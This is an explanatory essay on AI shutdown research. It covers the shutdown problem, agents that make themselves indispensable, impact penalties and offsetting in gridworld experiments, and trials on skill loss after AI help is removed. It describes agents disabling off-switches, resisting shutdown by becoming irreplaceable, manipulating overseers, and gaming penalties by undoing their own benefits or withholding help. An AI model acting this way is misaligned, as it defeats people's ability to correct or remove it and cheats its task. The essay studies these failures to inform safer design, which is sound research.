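# How Penalizing the Cost of Removing an AI Agent Can Reward Offsetting and Self-Sabotage

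## Why the cost of removing an AI agent matters, and how it could be penalized

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal with little step-by-step direction, for example by running code, sending messages, placing orders or adjusting machinery. The removal cost of such an agent is what people lose if they shut it down now. This cost is close to nothing for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but for one that schedules every operating theatre in a hospital, it may be so high that nobody will switch the program off, even with good reason to. One proposed remedy is to penalize the removal cost by subtracting it, suitably weighted, from the score that the agent tries to maximize. The agent then scores better by being easier to give up, but it may achieve this in ways that people would not like.

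### The shutdown problem

The idea grows out of the shutdown problem, which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named in *Corrigibility*. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes, which the agent maximizes) that would make it behave well around the button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduces the problem to three requirements. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, it should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently, since an agent that does nothing is easy to shut down but useless.

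This is hard because, for most goals, an agent achieves less when it is off than when it is on. Soares and colleagues used a small model to show why an obvious fix, promising the agent a fixed payoff for shutting down when the programmers press a button, fails. In the model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. If the payoff is too low compared with what the agent expects from carrying on, it will sacrifice some of its task to make a press less likely. If the payoff is too high, the agent will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

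*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the clause that bans an agent from causing a shutdown request, since an agent about to do great harm might well encourage people to stop it. Thorstad also doubts that the existing arguments and experiments show as much about shutdown resistance as others have concluded.

Much of the discussion concerns how an agent might disable its off switch, block access to it, or copy itself to another server. But people decide whether to use the switch, and an agent might try to influence them. Soares and colleagues already listed psychological manipulation of the programmers as one thing an agent might try. Lies and threats are the obvious forms of influence. An agent can also become so useful or so hard to replace that nobody will switch it off, even if it never lies or tampers with the switch.

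### Becoming indispensable

Carey and Everitt (2023) formalized this point in *Human Control*. In their model, an agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent responds. They call the agent obedient if it would shut down whenever the human asked. They call the human vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever she expects, given what she knows, that leaving the agent on would be worse than shutting it off. An obedient agent with a vigilant overseer may still be unsafe.

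An agent can keep doing harm even when its overseer is free to shut it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0 is a neutral level of welfare. Leaving the agent on is worth −5 to the people it serves, because it makes harmful mistakes. Shutting it off is worth −20, because payroll, stock control and the customer records all run through it. A vigilant overseer who compares the two leaves the agent on, so the harm continues even though nobody has deceived her and the agent would have obeyed a shutdown command.

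Carey and Everitt describe such an agent as avoiding shutdown "by making itself indispensable to the human". They close the loophole by also requiring caution, which means that people's expected welfare if the agent shuts down must not fall below the neutral level of 0. An agent that is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious then leaves people at or above neutral in expectation. This follows because whenever running is worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop and it does. People therefore do at least as well as they would under shutdown, where caution keeps their expected welfare at 0 or above.

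Without caution, even a fairly demanding test of human control can miss the problem. The non-obstruction test checks whether people would still do at least as well with the agent as they would by shutting it down if their values, and therefore their instructions, had been different. An indispensable agent can pass this test because it has itself made shutdown terrible.

All these definitions concern what the agent does and what follows from it, regardless of intent. This is appropriate because people can come to depend on a system that isn't trying to stay in service. For example, OpenAI withdrew its chat model GPT-4o in August 2025 and then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had asked for more time to move their work elsewhere,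 and that they preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. The company set the final retirement for 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, and newer models offered some of what its admirers had missed. Nothing in that account suggests that GPT-4o tried to avoid removal, but its users' attachment was enough to temporarily reverse the decision.

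The United States Defense Department took longer to remove Claude, Anthropic's model, after falling out with the company early in 2026 over its limits on military use. Claude was then the only AI model available on the military's classified systems. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a senior Pentagon official predicted that disentangling it would be enormously painful, and a senior administration official said rival models were "just behind" in specialized government work, which complicated an abrupt switch. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

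The department had meant to finish removing Claude by the end of August. According to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, which carries reporting by the BBC, people familiar with the matter said that the military was still using Claude in late September for intelligence work and in operations against Iran, and an official did not confirm until October that the use had ended. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former defense official, read the delay as a sign that such systems are hard to remove once an organization has built them into its other software. That is a plausible part of the explanation, but the reason for the delay remains unclear, and a lawsuit was under way at the same time. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* dates the appeals court ruling that let the department continue excluding Claude to 25 September.

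Stopping an agent can also do damage beyond the loss of a useful service. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares AI agents with process plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut things down in sequence. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. Perez objects that such rules treat stopping as a device, when it is also a decision that someone needs the authority, evidence and nerve to make. He had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop had been possible, his analysis attributed its absence to a lack of legal authority or technical capacity. That leaves open how often people had both but held back because they needed the system.

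*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes that situation: an organization keeps its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and tested handover procedures can all reduce the cost of an interruption.

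### Rewards and impact penalties

Whether an agent has a reason to lower the cost of removing it depends on how it is trained. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, the designer writes a reward, which assigns each state of the world a number that is higher when the task is going better. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, and training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

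Rewards leave things out. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path, and the policy with the highest reward may then go straight through the vase. Listing everything the robot should leave alone is hopeless. So researchers have proposed a blanket charge for disturbing the world, an impact penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most versions. With the symbol β for the weight, it reads:

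reward = task reward − β × (deviation from the baseline)

The baseline is a comparison state, and the deviation is some measure of how far the actual state has moved from it. The coefficient β ≥ 0 sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task. At β = 0 the robot ignores the vase, while at a very large β it may not move at all, because almost anything it does changes something.

Designers usually set a baseline by giving the agent a do-nothing action, which lets the world run on without its interference, and asking what state would result if the agent took that action instead. This works well for a cleaning robot but badly for a car on a highway because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, a driver who does nothing will probably crash.

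The choice of deviation measure matters just as much. One measure counts how many states have become harder to reach, so it penalizes breaking a vase more than moving it. Another, attainable utility preservation, compares how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals after its action and after doing nothing. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) includes a small test world with an off-switch, in which the episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within two time steps. Disabling it keeps the agent active when inaction would have led to shutdown, and the measure penalizes that difference heavily. This already penalizes avoiding shutdown by disabling the switch, but an agent that leaves the switch alone and makes itself irreplaceable is a different case.

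### Charging the agent for what its removal would cost

The proposal is to keep the general form and change what it measures. Let the deviation be what people would lose by removing the agent:

reward = task reward − β × (removal cost)

"What people would lose" can mean different things, because life after the agent's removal can be compared either with life with the agent or with life in a world that never had it.

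The nearest precedent is Carey and Everitt's suggestion to approximate their caution condition with impact penalties such as attainable utility preservation, which favour actions with small or reversible effects. They suggest an approximation because the condition refers to people's true welfare, which no designer can write down in full. But caution only requires that removing the agent not leave people below neutral. An agent worth 100 to people while it runs is cautious if removing it would return them exactly to neutral, although losing it would still hurt them. A penalty on removal cost can cover that case too, because it can keep rising with the loss even when nobody ends up below neutral.

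The charge should reward an agent for making itself easier to remove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent handles a small firm's invoices and earns a task reward of 10 a month. Removing it would cost the firm 8, mostly in missed payments and confusion. With β at 0.5, the agent's total is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. If it spends part of its time writing a manual, keeping the records in a format the firm's old software can open, and rehearsing a handover with the clerk who used to do the job, its task reward drops to 9, but the removal cost drops to 2. Its total rises to 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 8. In general, the agent gains by giving up x of task reward to lower the removal cost by y whenever x is less than β × y. Here x is 1 and β × y is 3.

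The same inequality causes the trouble, because it has no term for how the cost came down. Soares and colleagues distrusted penalty terms for a related reason. They expected a capable agent, if penalized for deceiving its programmers, to search for exotic ways of influencing people that fell outside the definition of "deception". They compared the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. A penalty on removal cost also gives the agent a reason to search for ways to reduce that cost, but some of the results are welcome, such as the manual and the rehearsed handover, which a prudent firm would ask for. Unwelcome results have a precedent in the offsetting that researchers have observed under earlier impact penalties, where an agent cancels its own effects to lower the measured penalty.

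People want an agent to lower its removal cost by leaving them better able to cope without it. It could also lower the cost, on at least some measures, in four ways that nobody would ask for. It can withhold or delay benefits, so that people have less to lose at the moment of measurement. It can make its contributions deliberately fragile, so that little of its work outlasts it. Shortly before an evaluation, it can undo value it has already created. Or it can avoid the tasks people need most and do work they would hardly miss.

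## Offsetting in earlier impact penalties

The standard example of offsetting comes from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), in which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a small simulated grid where an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase falls and breaks. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and its designers want it to stay put afterwards. Under some impact penalties, the agent learned to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, and the vase then fell and broke.

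The penalty itself produces this behaviour. Suppose the baseline is the world in which the agent never moved and the vase is broken. If the agent rescues the vase, the real world differs from the baseline at every step until the episode ends. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty for this difference is 1 per step. An agent that rescues the vase with 15 steps left and then stands still earns 50 − 15 = 35. An agent that puts the vase back, so that it breaks three steps after the rescue, is penalized for only those three steps and earns 50 − 3 = 47.

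Lindner and colleagues trace offsetting to what designers leave out of the reward. People usually want a task done for its consequences, in this case an unbroken vase. But a designer typically rewards something that signals completion, such as getting the vase off the belt, because the consequences are too many to list. The impact penalty still counts those consequences as disturbance. Once the agent has collected its reward, the consequences people wanted only add to its penalty.

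### The choice of baseline

Whether an agent gains by offsetting depends mostly on the baseline, and researchers have mainly considered three.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work. It gives the agent no reason to put the vase back, because the vase was whole at the start. But it also penalizes the agent for changes that other people or natural processes cause, so the agent may try to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they showed it with a sushi restaurant where a belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent runs an unrelated errand. Under two of the three measures they tried, this baseline led the agent to push the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would make many states of the world unreachable.

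The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene, but under this baseline the agent puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues implemented the baseline as an agent that takes a do-nothing action at every step. Armstrong and Levinstein, who proposed such a comparison in 2017, defined it as the case where nobody ever turns the system on. Their version is close to the never-deployed world that one kind of removal cost uses for comparison.

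The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it to prevent offsetting. With the invented numbers above, the agent receives a penalty of 1 when it lifts the vase, because in the baseline it left the vase alone. At the next step, the baseline already includes the rescued vase, so the agent receives no penalty for standing still and ends with 49. Putting the vase back would bring a new penalty. If that penalty were also 1, the agent would end with 48.

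The stepwise baseline alone misses damage that happens well after an action. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the comparison world also includes the fall. Both groups therefore used a model to simulate the two worlds forward with the agent idle, which they call an inaction rollout, and compared what followed. Turner and colleagues compared the two worlds at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones.

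### The conveyor-belt experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines with three measures of deviation. Unreachability is the difficulty of getting from the current state to the baseline state. Attainable utility is the measure already described, based on the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Relative reachability considers every state s the world could be in and averages the loss of access to it:

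relative reachability = average over s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state)

They also varied two settings. The first was discounting, which multiplies a state's reachability by 0.99 for each extra step the agent needs to get there. Without discounting, all that matters is whether the agent can reach the state. The second was whether relative reachability and attainable utility counted only losses, as in the formula, or gains as well.

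The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and updates it by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For every penalty, they tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that led to the best behaviour by the designers' true standard. Designers could not tune β this well in practice, so the results make the penalties look better than they would be in real use.

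No version of the penalty led to offsetting under the starting-state or stepwise baseline. Under the inaction baseline, five of the eight versions led to it and two did not. The eighth, a discounted form of attainable utility that counted only losses, sometimes avoided it, probably because training had not settled. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 in this world, so the penalty caused the offsetting, not the task.

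The pattern follows from what each version penalizes. An agent that rescues the vase can still reach any state in which the vase is broken, so an undiscounted measure that counts only losses gives no penalty, and the agent has nothing to offset. With discounting, those states count as less reachable because breaking the vase takes time. If it takes three steps, their reachability is 0.99³, or about 0.97, and the shortfall of 0.03 adds to the penalty at every remaining step. Counting gains also creates a penalty, because a whole vase allows states that cannot be reached once it has shattered. Moving around loses the agent no reward in this world, so even a tiny penalty is reason enough to put the vase back, which would explain why tuning β did not help.

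### The off-switch test

A second test in the same paper, which uses the off-switch world already described, counts against keeping the inaction baseline and counting only losses, without discounting. Under that baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, and left it alone when they also counted gains. In the comparison world the agent has been idle and is now off, so staying on is a gain, and a measure that ignores gains doesn't penalize it.

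With that baseline, no version of either measure reliably protected both the vase and the switch. Undiscounted unreachability protected both but failed a different test. It reaches its maximum as soon as it registers an irreversible change, so it penalizes the agent as much for pushing a box somewhere recoverable as for wedging it permanently in a corner.

Turner and colleagues examined the same choices in an ablation study, which removes or swaps one ingredient of a method at a time to see which matter. In four of their five gridworlds, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and had to avoid a side effect on the way: pushing a crate into a corner (the Options world), bumping into a pacing human (Damage), disabling an off-switch (Correction), or blocking a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). In the fifth, Offset, the agent earned 1 for rescuing a vase from the belt and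 had to avoid putting it back. The researchers recorded a loss of 2, hidden from the agent, whenever the side effect occurred.

The full method, attainable utility preservation, used the stepwise baseline with rollouts and penalized both gains and losses in the agent's ability to pursue 30 randomly generated goals. The other rows of the table show the results of changing one part of this method or using a different method.

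| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Inaction baseline instead of stepwise | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Starting-state baseline instead of stepwise | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Counts only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| No rollouts (model-free) | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
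| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Both agents that failed with the vase used the inaction baseline, and they broke the vase to end the penalty for having saved it. The agent without a penalty passed because it had no such reason to break the vase. The test used the discounted form of relative reachability, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the undiscounted form passes.

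The off-switch failures have two causes. Measures that count only losses do not penalize avoiding shutdown, as in the earlier experiment. The agent without rollouts failed because it compared acting with not acting over a single step, which greatly understates the effect of disabling the switch. Suppose the measure tracks only the goal of staying switched on, worth 1 per step, and each future step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. If the agent disables the switch now, its expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so its expected total is 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and being off is 250. Rollouts correct this by following the idle agent until it has shut down. The agent with the starting-state baseline also failed because of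 delayed effects.

The agent can reach its goal in the off-switch test only by disabling the switch, which means failing the test, so the best outcome is for it to let itself be shut down with its task undone.

In both studies, offsetting came from the inaction baseline, and switching to the stepwise baseline removed it. Both used tiny worlds and perfect models to work out what inaction would lead to. They therefore show which behaviour scores best under a given penalty and that simple learners and planners find it, but not how readily a large trained model would find it in a messier setting.

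### Turner's checklist

Alexander Turner, the first author of the second study, had earlier listed properties that a safe impact measure should have. One, "no offsetting," was that the measure should not give an agent a reason to lower its penalty artificially by making the world more like it was, or would have been. Another was that the measure should be shutdown-safe, meaning that it penalizes plans that would do great harm if somebody disabled the agent midway. People may want to stop an agent, and stopping it is difficult if its plans are harmless only once completed. Turner gave the example of juggling bombs, which has little impact as long as the juggler is good and nobody interrupts.

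Shutdown-safety covers only some of the harm that removing an agent can cause. A surgical robot halfway through an operation is neither shutdown-safe nor safe to remove. A program that runs the payroll every month and leaves nothing half-finished can be shutdown-safe, but the firm may still be unable to do without it.

Penalizing an agent for the effects of an interruption can also change when it acts. In one of Turner's early tests, an agent had to reach a goal without running over a dog. It delayed entering the dog's path until near the end of its plan, when it would no longer be penalized for possibly standing idle there. The delay was harmless in that world, but it shows that an agent can respond to such a penalty just by changing when it acts.

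Turner also distinguished two forms of offsetting. An agent can offset after the fact, by rescuing the vase and then returning it to the belt. It can also build in the offsetting beforehand, for example by making a device that, at the press of one button, lifts the vase off the belt and later puts it back. The agent then earns its reward for the rescue and does not need to act again.

If each action is penalized separately and no penalty is negative, an agent can't lower its total penalty by offsetting an effect after the fact. Turner proved this for an early version of attainable utility preservation. But offsetting that the agent sets up beforehand can avoid the penalty. The vase ends up broken whether the agent presses the button and then stands idle or nobody presses anything, so a comparison at a late enough step shows no difference in the vase's condition. Turner was unsure how to rule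 this out. Separately penalizing everything a device does after the agent starts it would put too high a penalty on ordinary projects, such as building a self-driving car to take somebody to work. Yet if designers allow such devices in general, agents can use them to do nearly everything that a ban on offsetting after the fact was meant to prevent. An agent that builds its contributions to vanish after its removal would be doing something similar.

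He later added a note to the list in which he withdrew his endorsement of grading impact measures this way and referred readers to his newer work. The terms "no offsetting" and "shutdown-safe" can still describe behaviour, but meeting every criterion on the list does not show that a measure is safe, even in his view.

### Offsetting that people want

Offsetting is sometimes desirable, although the earlier vase example suggests eliminating it altogether. The stepwise baseline seemed for a while to have done so. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) then gave an example in which people would want an agent to undo what it had done. The agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so it should close the door behind it.

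Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door. When it opens the door, the rollout predicts that the wind will break the vase, and the agent immediately receives a penalty of, say, 4. From then on, the comparison world is one in which the door stays open and the vase breaks, so the agent receives no further penalty if it walks away. Closing the door would use up a step without removing the earlier penalty. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly. It compares the outcome with a world where the agent never left the house and the vase is whole, so the agent is penalized if the vase breaks and can avoid that penalty by closing the door.

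Krakovna revised her view as a result. In 2021 she told AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was clearly the better choice, as she had when she wrote the earlier paper. She pointed out that it can even penalize closing the door, because that departs from what has become the default. She had also come to doubt the conveyor-belt test. In its first version, the agent repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off, collecting the reward each time. She stopped this with what she called a bit of a hack, changing the environment so that a vase put back on the belt moves ahead of the agent, which can never catch up with it. To her, this suggested that the reward had been poorly designed.

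Her change of mind rests on an argument, not a new experiment. The gridworlds in the 2020 paper tested for side effects and interference, but not for offsetting. The argument is still convincing, because anyone can work through the door example by hand, and simulating it would take only a few states.

Shutdown-safety requires the charge for opening the door, because if somebody disabled the agent on the doorstep, the door would stay open and the vase would break. But the agent never gets the charge back when it removes the danger, so an obvious repair is to give refunds. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review a penalty that charges the agent when it moves the world further from the baseline and credits it when it moves the world closer. They note that over a whole episode the charges and credits cancel, leaving only the final deviation, suitably discounted. With the inaction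 baseline, an agent under such a penalty would close the door, but it would also put the vase back on the belt if the vase would have broken by the end of the episode without the agent.

A refund fails here because it treats the two cases alike. In each, the agent has changed the world and could now bring it closer to what it would have been, but the changes had different purposes. People wanted the vase off the belt so that it would stay whole, and undoing that defeats the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, and the effects on the house were not part of the errand. Lindner and colleagues generalize that offsetting is desirable when it concerns states that were instrumental to the task, and undesirable when it concerns the consequences of completing it. Neither baseline captures this distinction, since the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to undo both kinds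 of effect and the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to undo either.

The 2020 paper proposed using the task reward to supply this information. Designers would use the inaction baseline, allow all offsetting, and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the finished state lasts, so that it loses reward if it breaks the vase. Lindner and colleagues found drawbacks in this approach. Because one kind of baseline permits both forms of offsetting and the other prevents both, they concluded in 2021 that "offsetting is still an unsolved problem" and called for a new baseline.

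Harder cases support their judgment. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, asked about an agent that develops a cure for cancer. The cure matters because people live longer and do things with the extra years, and no designer could list all of those effects in a reward. Krakovna contrasted this with an agent that causes pollution while building a nuclear power plant. People would want that agent to clean up the pollution, but would not want the first agent to reverse the gain in lifespan. She thought that telling the two cases apart may require information about human preferences. Another option was to reset the baseline once the agent finishes its task, but she called that hacky too and said she had no good answer.

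Naiff and Goel add that the harm from offsetting can depend on how long the agent waits. They consider some incentive for short-term offsetting desirable, because people want temporary disturbances, such as an open door, fixed promptly. They suspect that even unwanted offsetting may do little damage over a short period. Reversing an old change is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. One compromise is to reset the inaction baseline at regular intervals, so that the agent has a reason to undo recent effects but leaves older ones alone. The agent could still offset within each interval, and the penalty would miss any effect that appeared after the interval ended.

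## Three ways to measure the cost of removal

Comparing life after an agent's removal with life with the agent can give a very different answer from comparing it with life in a world that never had one. Three numbers cover both comparisons. W_on is how well people fare if the agent keeps running, W_off is how well they fare if they shut it down now, and W_never is how well they would be faring if nobody had ever deployed it. Each number covers the same stretch of time, say the coming year. They give three measures of removal cost:

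removal gap = W_on − W_off

lasting harm = max(0, W_never − W_off)

lasting trace = |W_off − W_never|

The removal gap is the loss people face when they decide whether to shut the agent down. Lasting harm is how much worse off they are after removal than if they had never had the agent, or zero if they are no worse off. The lasting trace is any change, good or bad, that remains after removal.

The measures can differ widely for the same agent. A translation service that a firm uses every day can have a large removal gap without causing any lasting harm, as long as its users don't lose their own language skills. An agent that organizes a vaccination campaign leaves a large lasting trace but has almost no removal gap once the campaign is over, because people stay protected without the agent.

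Lasting harm and the lasting trace resemble the earlier impact penalties with an inaction baseline. The trace counts gains and losses, while lasting harm counts only losses. The removal gap is closer to the stepwise baseline, since it compares two futures that start from the present. Unlike those earlier penalties, all three measures are in units of welfare, so designers need a proxy for welfare, such as a clinic's waiting times or the share of illnesses it catches.

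### Benefit and harm inside the removal gap

Adding and subtracting W_never splits the removal gap into two parts:

removal gap = (W_on − W_never) + (W_never − W_off)

The first bracket is the agent's benefit, meaning how much better off people are with it than if they had never had it. The second is the harm the agent would leave behind after removal. The equation holds for any value of W_never because that term cancels out. If people would be better off after removal than if they had never had the agent, the second bracket is negative and the gap is smaller than the benefit.

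A penalty on the gap is therefore also a penalty on the benefit, and an agent can lower it just by helping people less.

Suppose welfare at a clinic would be 50 if it had never had an agent (the numbers here are invented). The agent handles appointments, test results and referrals. If it does all of this work, welfare rises to 80, but the staff forget how to do the work themselves, and shutting the agent down would leave welfare at 35. The agent could instead do half of the work, stay idle, or train the staff while it serves. Training takes some of its time, so welfare while the agent runs (W_on) is 76 instead of 80, but the staff could then keep welfare at 50 without it.

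| What the agent does | W_on | W_off | Benefit | Lasting harm | Removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves fully | 80 | 35 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Serves by half | 65 | 42 | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Serves while training staff | 76 | 50 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Stays idle | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the task reward equals W_on, the agent's score under a penalty on the gap is

W_on − β × (W_on − W_off) = (1 − β) × W_on + β × W_off

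Under a penalty on lasting harm, the score is W_on − β × (lasting harm). The next table gives the scores for several values of β.

| What the agent does | Gap penalty, β = 0.5 | Gap penalty, β = 1 | Gap penalty, β = 1.5 | Harm penalty, β = 1 | Harm penalty, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves fully | 57.5 | 35 | 12.5 | 65 | 57.5 |
| Serves by half | 53.5 | 42 | 30.5 | 57 | 53 |
| Serves while training staff | 63 | 50 | 37 | 76 | 76 |
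| Stays idle | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without a penalty, full service scores 80 and training scores 76. Under the gap penalty, training scores higher than full service once β passes 4/19, or about 0.21, and remains the best option until β reaches 1, where it ties with idling. At β = 1.5, idling scores highest. Under the lasting-harm penalty, training scores highest at both β = 1 and β = 1.5, and would do so at any higher weight because it leaves no harm to penalize.

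The identity explains why things change at β = 1. Substituting it into the score under the gap penalty gives

score = W_never + (1 − β) × benefit − β × (W_never − W_off)

Each extra point of benefit raises the score by less than a full point when β is below 1 and lowers it when β is above 1. The threshold is 1 only because the task reward was assumed to equal W_on. If the reward rises by half a point for each point of welfare, the threshold falls to 0.5, and a designer who picks 0.75 as a cautious middle value gets an idle agent. Real task rewards capture welfare only roughly, so a designer may not know where the threshold lies.

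Training ties with idling at β = 1 because it leaves the staff exactly where they would have been. Suppose the agent taught them better methods than they had before, so that W_off was 58 and W_on was still 76. The gap would fall to 18, and the score at β = 1 would be 58, which beats idling. At β = 1.5 the score would be 49, and idling would narrowly win. The lasting-harm penalty gives the agent no extra credit for this better training, since the harm is already zero. A penalty on the lasting trace is worse because it penalizes the agent for the 8 points of improvement that remain. At β = 1, the better training would score 68 and the ordinary training 76.

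### Why sparing the benefit leaves part of the problem

The lasting-harm penalty looks like the better choice in this example, but people deciding whether to shut down an agent face the removal gap, because they can no longer choose the world W_never describes.

Suppose the clinic discovers that its agent may be leaking patient records, and the staff estimate the expected damage from leaving it on at 40. If the agent has been serving fully, keeping it is worth 80 − 40 = 40 and shutting it down is worth 35, so they keep it. Had they known of this risk at the start, they would have declined the agent, because never having it would have been worth 50. If the agent has instead been training the staff, keeping it is worth 36 and shutting it down is worth 50, so they shut it down.

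In general, people keep an agent as long as the danger they see in it is smaller than the removal gap, but they would have refused it at the start if that danger had exceeded its benefit. The agent that serves fully has a benefit of 30 and a removal gap of 45, so people tolerate a danger between 30 and 45 only because the agent has made removal costly. The width of that range, 15, is the lasting harm, so a penalty on lasting harm directly targets this kind of trap.

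It does nothing about the rest of the gap, which matters when people underestimate a danger. Suppose the staff put the leak at 20 when the true figure is 40. They would then keep even the agent that trained them, since 76 − 20 = 56 is more than 50, although keeping it is worth only 36. If the gap had been 15, they would have shut it down even with the same mistaken estimate. The more useful an agent is, the greater the danger people have to see before they give it up, even if it leaves no harm behind.

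People are more reluctant to shut an agent down when the removal gap is larger, but penalizing the gap discourages the agent from being useful. Penalizing lasting harm avoids discouraging usefulness, but does not account for the reluctance that usefulness causes. Changing β does not remove this conflict.

### Trials that take AI help away

People who perform worse after losing an AI tool may have lost a skill, or they may only lack the tool's help. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) stresses this distinction, which corresponds to the two brackets of the identity. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare people who lost the tool with people who never had it.

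*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in three randomized trials with 1,222 participants. In the first, 354 people recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 as an assistant for the first 12, while the control group had no AI at any point. The researchers had given the assistant each solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone solved the last three problems alone.

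On those last three problems, people who had lost the assistant solved 57 percent on average, against 74 percent in the control group. They also skipped more problems, 20 percent against 11 percent. But part of the difference may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with an AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The control group shrank from 163 to 120 people, while the AI group shrank only from 191 to 185.

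The second trial, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the assistant. The difference fell to 6 percentage points (71 percent against 77), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third trial, which tested 201 people on reading comprehension, the result was 76 percent against 89.

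Because the trials assigned the assistant at random, the control group's result estimates W_never and the AI group's estimates W_off. The difference estimates lasting harm, which was 17, 6 and 13 percentage points of problems solved in the three trials. The second trial's 6 points is the most trustworthy figure for fractions. None of the trials measured the removal gap, because nobody kept the assistant for the final problems. If people in the second trial would have solved, say, 95 percent of the final problems with the assistant, the gap would have been 24 points, with 18 from benefit and 6 from harm.

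"Lasting" overstates the finding, because participants used the AI for at most about 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterward. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect would last until the next day or grow with months of use. Participants also had little at stake, since their pay did not depend on correct answers.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second trial, the 61 percent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. This fits the idea that an agent can help people without leaving them less able to cope without it, as an earlier trial of AI tutoring in schools also suggested. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways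 from those who asked for hints or clarifications.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle study, shows why the comparison with a control group matters. The study randomly varied whether people could get AI help and how much it cost them. Between a first and a last round without AI, the control group, which had no access to AI help, improved by 1.95 correct items a minute, and people with cheap access improved by 1.32. Both groups got better with practice, so comparing people only with their own starting point would suggest that the AI had done no harm. People with cheap access improved by 0.63 items a minute less than the control group, although the evidence for that difference is weak (p < 0.10 in a one-sided test).

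### Colonoscopy before and after AI

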